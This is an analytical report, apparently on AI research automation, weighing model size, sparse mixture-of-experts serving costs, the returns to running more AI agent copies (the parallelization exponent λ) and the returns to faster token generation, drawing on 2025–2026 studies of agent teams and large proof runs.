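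*Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulated 192 ways of serving DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters. On average, communication took up 95.6 percent of the time. That average includes many poor set-ups and other ways of splitting a model, so it probably overstates the share a competent provider would face. The comparison between set-ups is more useful. The slowest took 20 times as long as the fastest, mostly because of differences in communication.

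Measurements of Kimi K3 show how much a model's total size can matter. Umans uses SemiAnalysis data to compare one server of eight B300 chips with two servers of eight B200 chips each, running the same agent sessions. The B300 server costs about 6 cents per million tokens (input and output combined) at its cheapest, and about 40 cents at 200 tokens per second. The two B200 servers cost between 70 cents and $2 per million tokens and don't get much past 50 tokens per second.

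The likely reason is memory. K3's weights take up at least 1.4 terabytes at 4-bit precision, which would nearly fill eight B200s and leave almost no room for the instances' histories. The B300 has about 50% more memory, so the model fits in one server, whereas the B200s have to exchange data over a slower network. Differences in software may also explain part of the gap. Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, so a small research group can't get the lowest costs by renting one or two chips.

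### What extra experts add to capability

Researchers usually measure how much experts help by the model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts new text better. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models* (2022), Clark and colleagues at DeepMind found that extra experts helped less as the underlying model grew, and predicted that they would stop helping once that model reached about 900 billion parameters. But they trained models of every size on the same amount of text and used large experts. Later studies with smaller experts and more data got much more favorable results.

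In *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), Abnar and colleagues at Apple varied total size and sparsity. For a fixed amount of training compute, the best models were larger and sparser, with fewer active parameters. For *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), Tian and colleagues on Ant Group's Ling team trained more than 300 models and used the results to design one with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active. It matched a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, using about a seventh of the compute.

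Moonshot ran a similar test before building K2, keeping eight experts active and varying the total. Reaching the same loss took 1.69 times as much training compute with 64 experts as with 384, and 1.15 times as much with 256 as with 384. A Chinese-language commentary, *论文专题讲解:Kimi K2* (2025), summarizes the test, and the model's report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes the final design.

That saving is real but modest for six times as many experts. If a developer splits extra training compute equally between model size and data, 1.69 times the compute is enough to train a model with 30 percent more active parameters on 30 percent more text.

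In 2026, Sarkar and colleagues fitted a formula to models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. In simplified notation, it is

loss = a/T^0.10 + b/D^0.21 + c·R^0.12 + j·R^0.56/(T^0.17 · G^0.95) + e

T is the total number of parameters, D the amount of training text, R the ratio of total to active parameters, and G how finely the developer has divided the experts. The other letters are fitted constants. Adding total parameters while keeping active parameters the same increases both T, which lowers the loss, and R, which raises it.

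For a model with 1 billion active parameters, 10 billion total parameters and G = 4, doubling only the total lowers the predicted loss by 0.027, while doubling both lowers it by 0.055. Adding only idle parameters therefore gives about half the benefit of doubling both.

*Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) fitted a different formula, in which doubling the number of experts gives a little over half the benefit of doubling everything. In that study, total parameters alone explained 93 percent of the variation in performance, while active parameters alone explained 64 percent. These percentages depend on how widely the researchers varied each quantity, so the agreement between the two formulas seems more informative. However, both formulas were fitted to results from models much smaller than K3.

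Mixture-of-experts models also predict better than dense models with the same number of active parameters. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found a clear improvement at 400 million and 1 billion active parameters. The best level of sparsity depends on which resource is limited. Sarkar and colleagues found that, for a fixed number of training operations, loss kept falling up to the sparsest models in their data, which had 1.5 percent of parameters active. But on 512 chips, the sparsest models in a related comparison took 1.7 times as long per operation as the densest, and a less sparse model did best with a fixed amount of hardware and time.

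### Recall and reasoning

Loss averages over everything a model has to predict. A research agent needs both broad knowledge and the ability to work through new problems, and extra experts may not help equally with both.

In *Mixture of Parrots* (2024), Jelassi and colleagues argued that adding experts improves memorization more than reasoning. When they added experts and kept the active parameters fixed, the models got steadily better at memorizing facts, such as the entries in an invented phone book, but their reasoning stopped improving. The researchers also proved that a mixture-of-experts model below a certain width can't solve some problems about networks of connected points, however many experts it has, while a slightly wider dense model can.

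The proof concerns models that answer directly. A model that writes out its reasoning can reuse its parameters for each new token, so the limit may not apply to current reasoning models in the same way. Nakamura and colleagues partly addressed this in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025). They found that among models with the same training loss, those with more active compute reasoned better, and that neither reinforcement learning nor extra inference compute changed this pattern.

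They also offered another explanation for some of the weakness. Memorization improved with more total parameters, but reasoning was best at a particular ratio of training text to total parameters. A model with too many experts for its training data may therefore reason worse. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* is consistent with this, since it found that mixture-of-experts models overfit more than dense ones when developers repeat the training data. If too little data is the main problem, more data would fix part of the weakness without making the model more expensive to run.

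Today's leading open models show that a very sparse model can reason well. Kimi K3 uses less than 4 percent of its parameters for each token. In Moonshot's tests, it scored 93.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 92.6 for Claude Fable 5 and 94.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On MLS-Bench-Lite, in which agents try to invent machine-learning methods, K3 scored 48.3, Fable 5 scored 49.9 and Sol scored 46.2. K3 was further behind on CritPt, a test of research-level physics, with 23.4 compared with 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for Sol.

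These results show that sparse models are good for more than recall. They don't show that K3's idle parameters helped it reason, because K3 also has 104 billion active parameters, and we can't compare its design with those of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which are unpublished. The right comparison would be a dense model with 104 billion parameters and the same training, but nobody seems to have built one. For now, it is reasonable to expect extra experts to help research somewhat less than the improvement in loss suggests.

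### Size, speed and copies in a sparse model

Suppose a developer doubles the number of experts in DeepSeek-V3 and keeps the active parameters the same. If adding these idle parameters counts as half a doubling of the whole model, each instance's research productivity rises by a factor of 2^(κ/2). With the κ estimates of 0.7 and 1.2 from Davidson's figures, the gain is 27 or 52 percent.

The table shows how much the cost per token would rise on the same H100s, first with communication included and then without it. The last column assumes that better attention shrinks the cache to a tenth the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

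| Instances sharing the weights | Short histories | 140,000 tokens of history | 140,000 tokens, compact cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 4% | 5% |
| 128 | 74% | 28% | 64% |
| 512 | 97% | 13% | 59% |
| 12,000 | 0% | 1% | 6% |

With short histories, the larger model's extra capability doesn't justify its extra running cost at a few hundred instances, but that extra cost is almost zero above ten thousand instances. With long histories and a cache like DeepSeek-V3's, doubling the experts looks worthwhile at most batch sizes, mainly because reading the history already costs so much. The compact cache lowers the cost of every token, so the extra experts are not worth their cost at intermediate batch sizes.

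With eight instances, the extra experts add little to the cost. But with short histories, each token already costs more than 150 times as much as it would with thousands of instances, so a developer would pay for this setup only to get exceptional speed.

A large sparse model is therefore better suited to running many slow copies than moderately fast ones. A developer with enough work for thousands of copies can use a larger sparse model to gain capability without giving up many copies. If it wants faster copies in batches of a hundred or so, a smaller or denser model may produce more research for the same money. Increasing the active parameters, which seems to be needed for at least some kinds of reasoning, still raises the cost of each token at any batch size.

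## How fast do the returns to more copies fall?

A developer that switches off half its copies loses half its tokens, but probably less than half its research. How much it loses depends on the parallelization exponent, λ. If n copies work at once, their combined labor counts as

n^λ

copies working without any loss. With λ = 1, 50 times as many copies do 50 times as much research. With λ = 0.4, they count as only about 5 times the labor, because 50^0.4 is 4.8.

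| λ | Labor of 10 copies | Labor of 50 copies | Labor of 1,000 copies | Labor lost by halving the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 5 | 15 | 126 | 38% |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 16 | 24% |

At λ = 0.4, the thousandth copy adds less than 1 percent of what the first added. Making every copy 50 times faster would avoid these diminishing returns, though waiting for experiments would reduce the gain.

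The exponent comes from the economist Charles Jones, whose growth models from the 1990s describe the production of ideas as

new ideas per year = δ × L^λ × A^φ

L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how much past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate each other's research, which economists call "stepping on toes".

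It is hard to estimate λ by itself from long-run data. When the number of researchers and the stock of ideas both grow at steady rates, ideas grow λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as researchers, so the data determine only that ratio. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 2 percent. Then λ = 1 with φ = −1 fits, and so does λ = 0.4 with φ = 0.2. The ratio is enough for some questions. In conventional models, for example, historical growth rates determine whether AI systems improving AI could overcome diminishing returns, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that they could. But a developer choosing between more copies and faster ones needs to know λ itself.

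People who discuss automated AI research have used values of λ from about 0.4 to 1, without much evidence for either end. The low end, which penalizes extra copies most, seems to go back to studies of human software teams. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, the number of effective researchers rises in proportion to inference compute, which amounts to λ = 1.

### Chains of dependent steps

Part of the loss comes from the structure of the work. Suppose a project takes W hours of work in total, and its longest chain of steps that must follow one another takes D hours. With p workers,

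time ≥ max( W/p , D )

If W is 1,000 hours and D is 100, the project takes at least 100 hours whether it has ten workers or a thousand. Adding workers can therefore make it at most W/D, or ten, times as fast. If no worker is ever idle while a step is ready to start, p workers take at most W/p + D hours, so ten workers can finish in at most 200. Doubling every worker's speed halves both W/p and D, so it helps no matter how many workers there are.

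A related formula, Amdahl's law, gives the highest possible speedup when a share f of the work has to be done in sequence and the rest divides perfectly:

speedup = 1 / ( f + (1 − f)/p )

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) tested the law on teams of AI agents by varying how many subtasks depended on others. The law gave a clear upper limit on the speedup. Teams gained most on highly parallel tasks and almost nothing on highly serial ones, even though the experimenters had assigned the subtasks in advance to keep coordination simple.

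With f = 0.1, 50 workers are 8.5 times as fast as one, which corresponds to λ = 0.55. Another fiftyfold increase, to 2,500 workers, raises the speed by only 18 percent, which corresponds to λ = 0.04. So a single λ can describe research only over a limited range of team sizes. A value that fits a team of ten may be much too high for a team of ten thousand.

Much of the disagreement about λ is about how much research can be done in parallel. As their number grows, extra copies remain useful for longer if most problems have many possible solutions that researchers can pursue side by side than if progress depends on a few long chains of steps that must be done in order.

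### A ceiling on useful copies

Trammell thinks the standard formula is wrong for very large workforces because it implies that, with any λ above zero, enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. A factory owner who doubles every input can at least double output, but a second copy of the same research paper is worth almost nothing. More researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

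Trammell calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology". It includes tools such as accurate simulators, which let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In the proposed model,

effective research inputs = min( research inputs , what parallelization technology can absorb )

What happens after AI automates research then depends on how fast the ceiling rises:

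- If it rises at least as fast as effective research inputs, the standard model still holds.
- If it rises more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates without limit, but more slowly.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the ceiling has. That could change if the number of AI researchers grows much faster than any human workforce has.

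For a developer with a fixed budget, the number of copies it can use now matters more than how fast that number grows. If current tools can support 10,000 useful copies and the developer can afford 20,000, it should spend the other half of the money on speed or a larger model. The limit is probably gradual, with each extra copy adding less as the total approaches it. It also depends on the model, since more capable agents should be better at dividing up work.

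One reply to Trammell is that future models might exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages, which would remove much of the coordination problem. Even then, many experiments would have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

Nobody has measured the ceiling for AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. Keeping the period fixed would help to distinguish the loss caused by working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem.

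Trammell also suggests studying how people have improved NanoGPT training. Contributors to a public contest set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. If most of these improvements work independently, a larger group could have found them all at the same time, but if they work only in combination with earlier ones, people probably had to find them in order.

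### Do copies make good colleagues?

Values of λ based on human teams may be too low for AI. New copies need no training and are as able as the original. A laboratory that doubles its staff usually has to hire people less suited to the work than those it already has, and a λ estimated from human teams may include that loss.

On the other hand, copies share the original's blind spots. A thousand identical research groups might come up with the same twenty ideas fifty times over. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of ρ, then N agents carry as much information as

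N / ( 1 + (N − 1)ρ )

independent ones. This is Amdahl's law again, with ρ in place of the serial share f. With a correlation of 0.1, 50 agents are worth 8.5 independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than ten.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a way to estimate from a small pilot how many members of a team contribute independent evidence. The method fits a law with an exponent β. If β is positive, more agents keep adding evidence, but if it is close to zero, the team's evidence has a hard ceiling. The method is most useful when all the agents answer the same question. Copies can contribute more by working on different questions, but they first have to choose different ones.

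Avoiding duplicate work is difficult even for agents that share their notes. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents rewriting a software library in assembly language. Within 13 minutes, two of them had each built the same two features, and the second versions did not improve the best score. They started on the first feature before either could see the other's attempt. For the second, one agent had announced its plan in the shared notes, but the other would have seen this only by rereading the right note. A manager assigning tasks could prevent such overlaps, but would also have to keep up with every agent's results.

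Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can use each other as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They have more trouble with long-lived colleagues who have their own goals and no clear rank. Research that divides into well-defined requests should therefore have a higher λ than research that needs continuing discussion among equals.

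### Evidence from teams of agents

The broadest controlled comparison of single agents and teams is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, alone and in four kinds of team. Each set-up had the same token budget, about 4,800 tokens per trial on average, so each member of a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone.

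On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 63 percent and a single agent scored 35 percent. The team members could research filings, news and a company's operations separately, and the coordinator combined their findings. On planning tasks from the game Minecraft, in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. Teams were also slightly worse at fixing software issues. Across all the tasks and kinds of team, the average effect of using a team was close to zero. Teams tended to help only when a single agent succeeded less than 45 percent of the time.

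Kim and colleagues also found that the total number of turns (rounds of reasoning and response) grew roughly with the 1.7th power of the number of agents. Extrapolating to ten agents gives 157 turns, compared with 7 for one agent. They conclude that with a fixed budget, each agent in a team of more than three or four has too few tokens left for reasoning. But that limit surely depends on the size of the budget. A research agent may use millions of tokens on a task, so it has room for many more messages than an agent with a share of 4,800 tokens.

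Dividing a fixed number of tokens among more agents doesn't measure λ directly. To do that, an experimenter can give every added agent its own tokens and see how much sooner the larger team gets to the same result. If labor is n^λ, then

λ = ln(speedup) / ln(increase in agents)

Three studies give enough information for a rough calculation. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of agents that run scientific experiments. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to work as an organization with a chief executive and up to eight specialists. *Agensh* (2026) reports results for much larger teams, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, on five large tasks scored by automatic tests.

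| Study | Agents | Speedup to a similar result | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AutoScientists* | 2 to 9 | 3.25 | 0.8 |
| Zarov and colleagues | 1 to 9 | about 3 | 0.5 |
| *Agensh*, one task | 8 to 128 | about 3 | 0.4 |

These values cover most of the range people have assumed for AI research. They fall as the teams get larger, as Amdahl's law would predict, but the tasks and models differ too much for this to be strong evidence. Each estimate is also uncertain. The larger team in *AutoScientists* probably ran more experiments at once, so extra labor may not have been its only advantage. Zarov and colleagues calculated their times instead of measuring them, and their organizations may not have kept all nine agents busy. The times in *Agensh* come from checkpoints half an hour apart, so the true speedup could be as low as two (λ = 0.25) or much higher than three.

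The final scores in *Agensh* show how much the estimated returns depend on the measure of output. In six hours, one agent passed an average of 19.3 percent of the tests, teams of 8 passed 20.7 percent, teams of 32 passed 26.5 percent and teams of 128 passed 28.8 percent. If we treated the share of tests passed as the amount of research done, λ would be less than 0.1. That is too pessimistic, because the remaining tests are presumably harder than the ones already passed. On the task of rebuilding pandoc, a document converter, going from 128 to 1,024 agents raised the score from 51 to 55 percent.

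Training can make a team more effective. The team that Zarov and colleagues trained scored 39.0 percent on a set of advanced mathematical proofs, compared with 23.8 percent for the same model working alone. When they put two other models into the same kind of team without that training, scores fell on 12 of 16 benchmarks. This fits Trammell's view that developers can improve how well research divides. But much of the gain came from using more tokens. A single agent that used as many tokens as the team got about four fifths of the average gain, although it took three times as long.

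In most studies of small teams, performance peaked or levelled off at between five and eight agents. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best in teams of seven. In *AgentFugue* (2026), identical agents shared their findings while searching the web, and the average quality of each agent's work stopped improving at about five agents. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that performance rose and then fell as teams grew, while token use rose with the square of the number of agents. On logical reasoning, eight agents using an older Llama model did much worse than one.

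These team sizes seem to depend more on how the agents communicate than on any general limit, since the teams in *Agensh* were still improving at more than a hundred agents. Some of the sizes also aren't based on output. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) puts the best size at about eight agents based on tokens used per agent, which was lowest at that size but doesn't measure the quality of the software.

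A developer can also split its copies into separate teams. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) found that several medium-sized teams did better than the same total number of agents working alone or in one big team. Lone agents give the developer many results to choose from, but these are worse on average than the single result from one big team. With several teams, the developer still has to pick out the best team's work, which is difficult without a reliable checker. The evidence for teams of more than ten agents comes from only a few runs.

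*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for how well a group of AI research agents performs when N of them work for t hours:

score = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α × log(γt + 1) × log(βN + 1)

The other letters are fitted constants. For a fixed number of agent-hours, this score is highest when βN = γt, so the best plan lies between one agent working for a very long time and many agents working for a few minutes each. The formula also implies that λ keeps falling as N grows. But diminishing returns were built into the formula before it was fitted, so the fit is weak evidence about what happens with thousands of agents.

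More time for one agent can't always replace more agents, either. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent had to rebuild a program from a description and 34 examples. It passed 706 of 949 hidden tests after 10.5 hours and only 714 after 20. After six hours, its output matched all the examples, so it began inventing its own test cases. In the last six hours, it spent most of its effort on those cases and almost none on the features where many of the remaining failures were. A second agent with a different idea of what to check might have helped more than giving the first agent another ten hours or doubling its speed.

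### The largest runs

TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Openai Uses 10,000 Agents to Pursue Navier-Stokes Proof* (Cole, 2026) reports that the agents then spent 17 hours on formal verification, in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

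The 88-hour run used 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. If λ is 1, a single agent would have needed the full 100 years to find the proof. It would have needed about six years if λ is 0.7, and less than five months if λ is 0.4. The result is compatible with all three values. A team of 1,000 might have taken ten times as long as the 10,000 agents did, or only two or three times as long, or might never have found the proof. The run shows that 10,000 agents were enough, but measuring how much each of them added would require a smaller team working on the same problem with the same model.

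Anthropic has come closer to such a comparison. In September 2026, dozens of its Claude agents finished the first complete machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem after 11 days. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced the proof. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a time of 30 hours, presumably for the same run, which would make that run almost nine times as fast as the first. If "dozens" means 50, the number of agents rose twentyfold and λ would be about 0.7.

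But the larger team also used a newer model, Fable 5.2, which generates text up to 30 percent faster than its predecessor. If the new model alone doubled the speed of the work, λ would be only 0.5. Anthropic could settle this by having 50 agents repeat the proof with the new model and the same tools.

Also in September, about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing tool. Again, there was no smaller team to compare them with. A database search is also easy to divide, since each agent can take a different part of the data.

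Machine-checked proofs are also unusually easy to divide among agents. A mathematician or an agent can break a theorem into smaller statements, called lemmas, and write each one in a precise formal language. One agent can then use a lemma that another has not yet proved, because its exact wording is already fixed. A program checks each proof in full, so nobody has to trust or read the other agent's work. Mathematicians had also proved Fermat's Last Theorem decades earlier, so the agents already knew the general route.

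AI research has few of these advantages. Two changes to a training method may each help alone but cancel out when combined, so researchers have to test them together. Checking a result can take a long training run, and a noisy score can make a useless change look good. λ is therefore probably lower for AI research than for formal proof, perhaps much lower. Work that comes with reliable automatic tests, such as making a program run faster without changing its output, should have a λ closer to that of formal proof.

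### Research that may need one long chain of thought

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that some work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) can't be divided among many people. A researcher may need years to develop a new theory because each idea builds on the one before. Soares concluded that research that speeds up AI in general can do harm even if it helps alignment more, because it leaves fewer years for this kind of work.

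If Soares is right, λ is close to zero for part of alignment research, so adding copies would do little to speed up that part. Faster copies could still help. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) makes a similar argument about new ideas in general. It treats insight as serial, so more agents don't produce it any sooner, but a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such thinking in a few days. This conclusion follows from how the model defines novel work, though, and the claim that insight can't be divided needs evidence.

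One reply is that work that looks serial may still be divisible. Researchers can develop rival theories at the same time, while others look for counterexamples or work out special cases. A person who spends five years on a theory spends much of that time on calculations and dead ends that colleagues could have worked through.

The Navier–Stokes result gives this reply some support, since many people would have expected such a problem to need years of thought. But in 88 hours, one agent writing 50 tokens per second could produce about 16 million tokens, as much as a person thinks in 66 working days by the estimate of 240,000 tokens a day. So the proof may still have depended on a long chain of thought.

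Copies can also shorten a chain by working ahead. Suppose each step has three possible results, and a copy can start on the next step by assuming one of them. Four copies can then do two steps at once, with one on the current step and three on the possible next ones. Thirteen copies can do three steps at once, and about 10,000 can do nine, which makes the chain up to nine times shorter and gives a λ of about 0.24. This is a very inefficient use of copies, but it may be worthwhile if the developer can't buy more speed. It works only if someone can list the possible results in advance, which is hardest for the kind of theory Soares had in mind.

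## When does faster thinking shorten a research cycle?

Faster copies avoid the losses from working in parallel that push λ below 1, but speed helps only while they are generating tokens. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers. Much of their work follows a cycle of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analyzing the results. Generating tokens faster shortens the thinking in this cycle, but not the training runs.

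Let G be the hours an agent spends generating tokens in one cycle at standard speed, E the hours it spends waiting for experiments and tools, and m the number of times faster than standard it now generates. Then

cycle time = G/m + E

If a research cycle consists of four hours of thinking and four hours of running experiments, it takes 8 hours at standard speed. Thinking 50 times as fast cuts it to 4.08 hours, so the agent completes almost twice as many cycles in the same time.

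The thinking share θ is the fraction of the cycle that the agent spends generating tokens, here one half. If θ is the share at standard speed, then

speedup = 1 / ( (1 − θ) + θ/m )

This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting time in place of the steps that workers can't share. Even instant thinking can't speed up the cycle by more than a factor of 1/(1 − θ). As the agent gets faster, waiting takes up a larger share of the cycle, so θ falls.

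| Speed multiple | Cycle, hours | Thinking share at that speed | Extra cycles from doubling the speed again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 6 | 33% | 20% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 17% | 9% |
| 14 | 4.29 | 7% | 3% |
| 50 | 4.08 | 2% | 1% |

At any speed, 1 percent more speed gives about θ percent more cycles per hour, using the value of θ at that speed.

### How much of the time is thinking?

Cerebras compared the standard and Ultrafast versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval, a benchmark of professional knowledge work. Er reports that the model finished the tasks 5.6 times sooner on Ultrafast, which generates tokens up to 14 times as fast as OpenAI's standard tier. Solving the formula for θ gives

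θ = (1 − 1/5.6) / (1 − 1/14) = 0.88

so about 88 percent of the original time went to generating tokens.

The estimate of 88 percent for θ assumes that the slower runs used the standard tier, which Er doesn't confirm. According to OpenAI's *Fast Mode*, OpenAI raised Fast mode's speed to 2.5 times standard on July 30, 2026, and Cerebras ran its test the next day. If the slower runs used Fast mode, Ultrafast generated tokens only 5.6 times as fast (14 divided by 2.5). That equals the measured gain, so θ would be 100 percent. The match is probably a coincidence, because agents doing such tasks normally spend some time on tools. But 14 is also a maximum, and a smaller real difference in speed would imply a higher θ. The estimate is therefore best taken as a minimum for this kind of work, provided the two versions wrote about the same number of tokens.

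Other measurements of θ range from almost 1 to about 0.1. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that running the model took 71 to 98 percent of the time on several agent benchmarks. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026), running commands took 39 percent of the time on three coding benchmarks, which leaves at most 61 percent for the model. *AgentCgroup* (2026) put the model's share at only 40 to 45 percent on coding tasks, largely because it counts the start-up time of the agent and its software environment. Without it, the model's share would be about 65 to 80 percent.

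Two studies measured agents whose work included some research. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which the researchers and other developers used coding agents for their own work, including research on computer systems. The model accounted for 41 percent of the time between a request and the finished response. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten kinds of agent. One of them did automated research on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competition tasks, and its experiments took 90 percent of the running time.

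| Kind of work | Thinking share | Speedup with tokens 14 times as fast | Speedup with instant tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work (GDPval) | 88% | 5.6 | 8.7 |
| Various agent benchmarks | 71–98% | 2.9–11 | 3.4–50 |
| Coding benchmarks | up to 61% | up to 2.3 | up to 2.6 |
| Developers' own use of coding agents | 41% | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Machine-learning experiments | up to 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The last row is the most relevant to a developer automating AI research, and it gives almost no reason to run faster instances. But it comes from one agent with one model, and Chang and colleagues stress that such shares depend on the equipment. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a slow model can spend most of it waiting for slow tools once the model is faster.

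Writing tokens faster can also save less time than the thinking share suggests, because that share usually includes the wait for the first token. In the sessions Zhu and colleagues collected from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a typical step produced 184 tokens. The wait for the first token was an estimated 3.1 seconds, and writing them all took about 3 seconds more. Writing 14 times as fast would shorten the step from 6.1 seconds to 3.3, less than a twofold speedup.

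OpenAI ran into this problem when it prepared a small coding model that generates about 1,000 tokens per second, compared with 65 for its earlier flagship models. Yu and Nathan (2026) explain in *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* that the company's servers reprocessed the whole conversation at every request. This delay hardly mattered when the model was slow, but with the faster model, users were left waiting for the servers. OpenAI then kept a connection open and processed only the new text, which made agents up to 40 percent faster overall. So part of E is ordinary software overhead, which becomes worth removing once the model generates tokens quickly.

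OpenAI expects Ultrafast to replace overnight experiments with several rounds a day, which is harder to fit into the formula. It describes its researchers using the tier to search for information, query data and summarize results, none of which makes a training run finish sooner. Suppose an overnight batch takes 12 hours and the staff want three rounds in an eight-hour day. Each round then has to be 4.5 times as fast. If tokens are generated 14 times as fast, that is possible only if generating them took at least 84 percent of the original 12 hours. That could be true of experiments that test how a model answers questions or uses tools, which are mostly inference, but it seems unlikely for experiments that train models. Some of the gain may instead come from finishing batches during working hours, since results that are ready at two in the morning wait until someone arrives at nine.

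### What sets the length of an experiment?

A training run is a series of steps, each starting from the weights the previous step produced. At each step, the chips process a batch of text, work out how to adjust the weights and update them. More chips can share the work within a step, but they can't start a step before the previous one has finished. They also have to exchange results at every step, which takes time, as it does when they generate tokens.

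Suppose a training run has 200,000 steps of 20 seconds each, so it lasts 46 days, and 4 seconds of every step is communication time that doesn't shrink as the developer adds chips. With ten times as many chips, a step takes 5.6 seconds and the run lasts 13 days, which is only 3.6 times as fast. Even with unlimited chips, the run would take more than nine days. Larger batches can reduce the number of steps, but beyond some size they mostly waste compute.

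The value of fast thinking therefore depends on the kind of run an agent is waiting for. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens between experiments, as assumed in the table, the writing takes 33 minutes at 50 tokens per second and 2.4 minutes at 14 times that speed.

| Experiment | Length | Thinking share at standard speed | Speedup with tokens 14 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record NanoGPT run | 1.4 minutes | 96% | 9.1 |
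| A one-hour test | 1 hour | 36% | 1.5 |
| An overnight run | 10 hours | 5% | 1.05 |
| Training a frontier model | 2 months | 0.04% | 1.00 |

Ordinary tool calls follow a similar pattern. Of the calls that Zhu and colleagues recorded, the 4 percent that lasted more than a minute took 85 percent of the total tool time. An agent that mostly does quick edits and searches would gain a lot from faster thinking until it had to run a long test. Some of the waiting is avoidable here too. In Codex, almost a fifth of the measured tool time was spent outside the tools, probably on tasks such as approving commands and starting programs.

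Experiments may also have to wait for chips. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies, one of whom said experiments already faced a backlog. With a backlog, faster thinking may not shorten the cycle at all. Suppose 100 agents share chips that can run 50 experiments at once, and each cycle has four hours of thinking and four of experiment. At any time, half the agents are thinking and the other half are running experiments, which keeps all the chips busy. If the agents think 50 times as fast, the chips still complete only 50 experiments every four hours. The average cycle stays at eight hours, but almost half of it is now spent in the queue. The developer could keep the chips just as busy with 51 of the fast agents, so the extra speed reduces the number of agents needed, but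 the same number of experiments takes just as long.

### Using the spare time

The formula treats E as fixed, but a researcher with time to think might find ways to learn more from each hour of experiments. During a four-hour run, an agent thinking at 50 times the standard speed can do 200 hours of standard-speed thinking. At a standard speed of 50 tokens per second, that is 36 million tokens, or about 150 human workdays by the earlier estimate of 240,000 tokens a day.

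In March 2024, Forethought asked its five researchers about a similar situation in which each employee of their company was replaced by 30 AI copies with the same skills, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company had enough extra chips to run the copies, but its compute for experiments grew at the usual rate. The table gives the researchers' estimates as multiples of the normal pace. The last three columns cover only the experimental part of a project.

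| Researcher | One past project | Overall AI progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5–3 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 2–10 | 3.3 | 1.5–2 | less than for bugs | more than for bugs |
| 3 | 8–11, perhaps far more | 20 | 2–5 | 2–4 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.5–10 | 2–5 | 2–5 | "massively" faster |
| 5 | no estimate | 3–10 | 1.05 | 1.1–1.15 | 1.15–1.2 |

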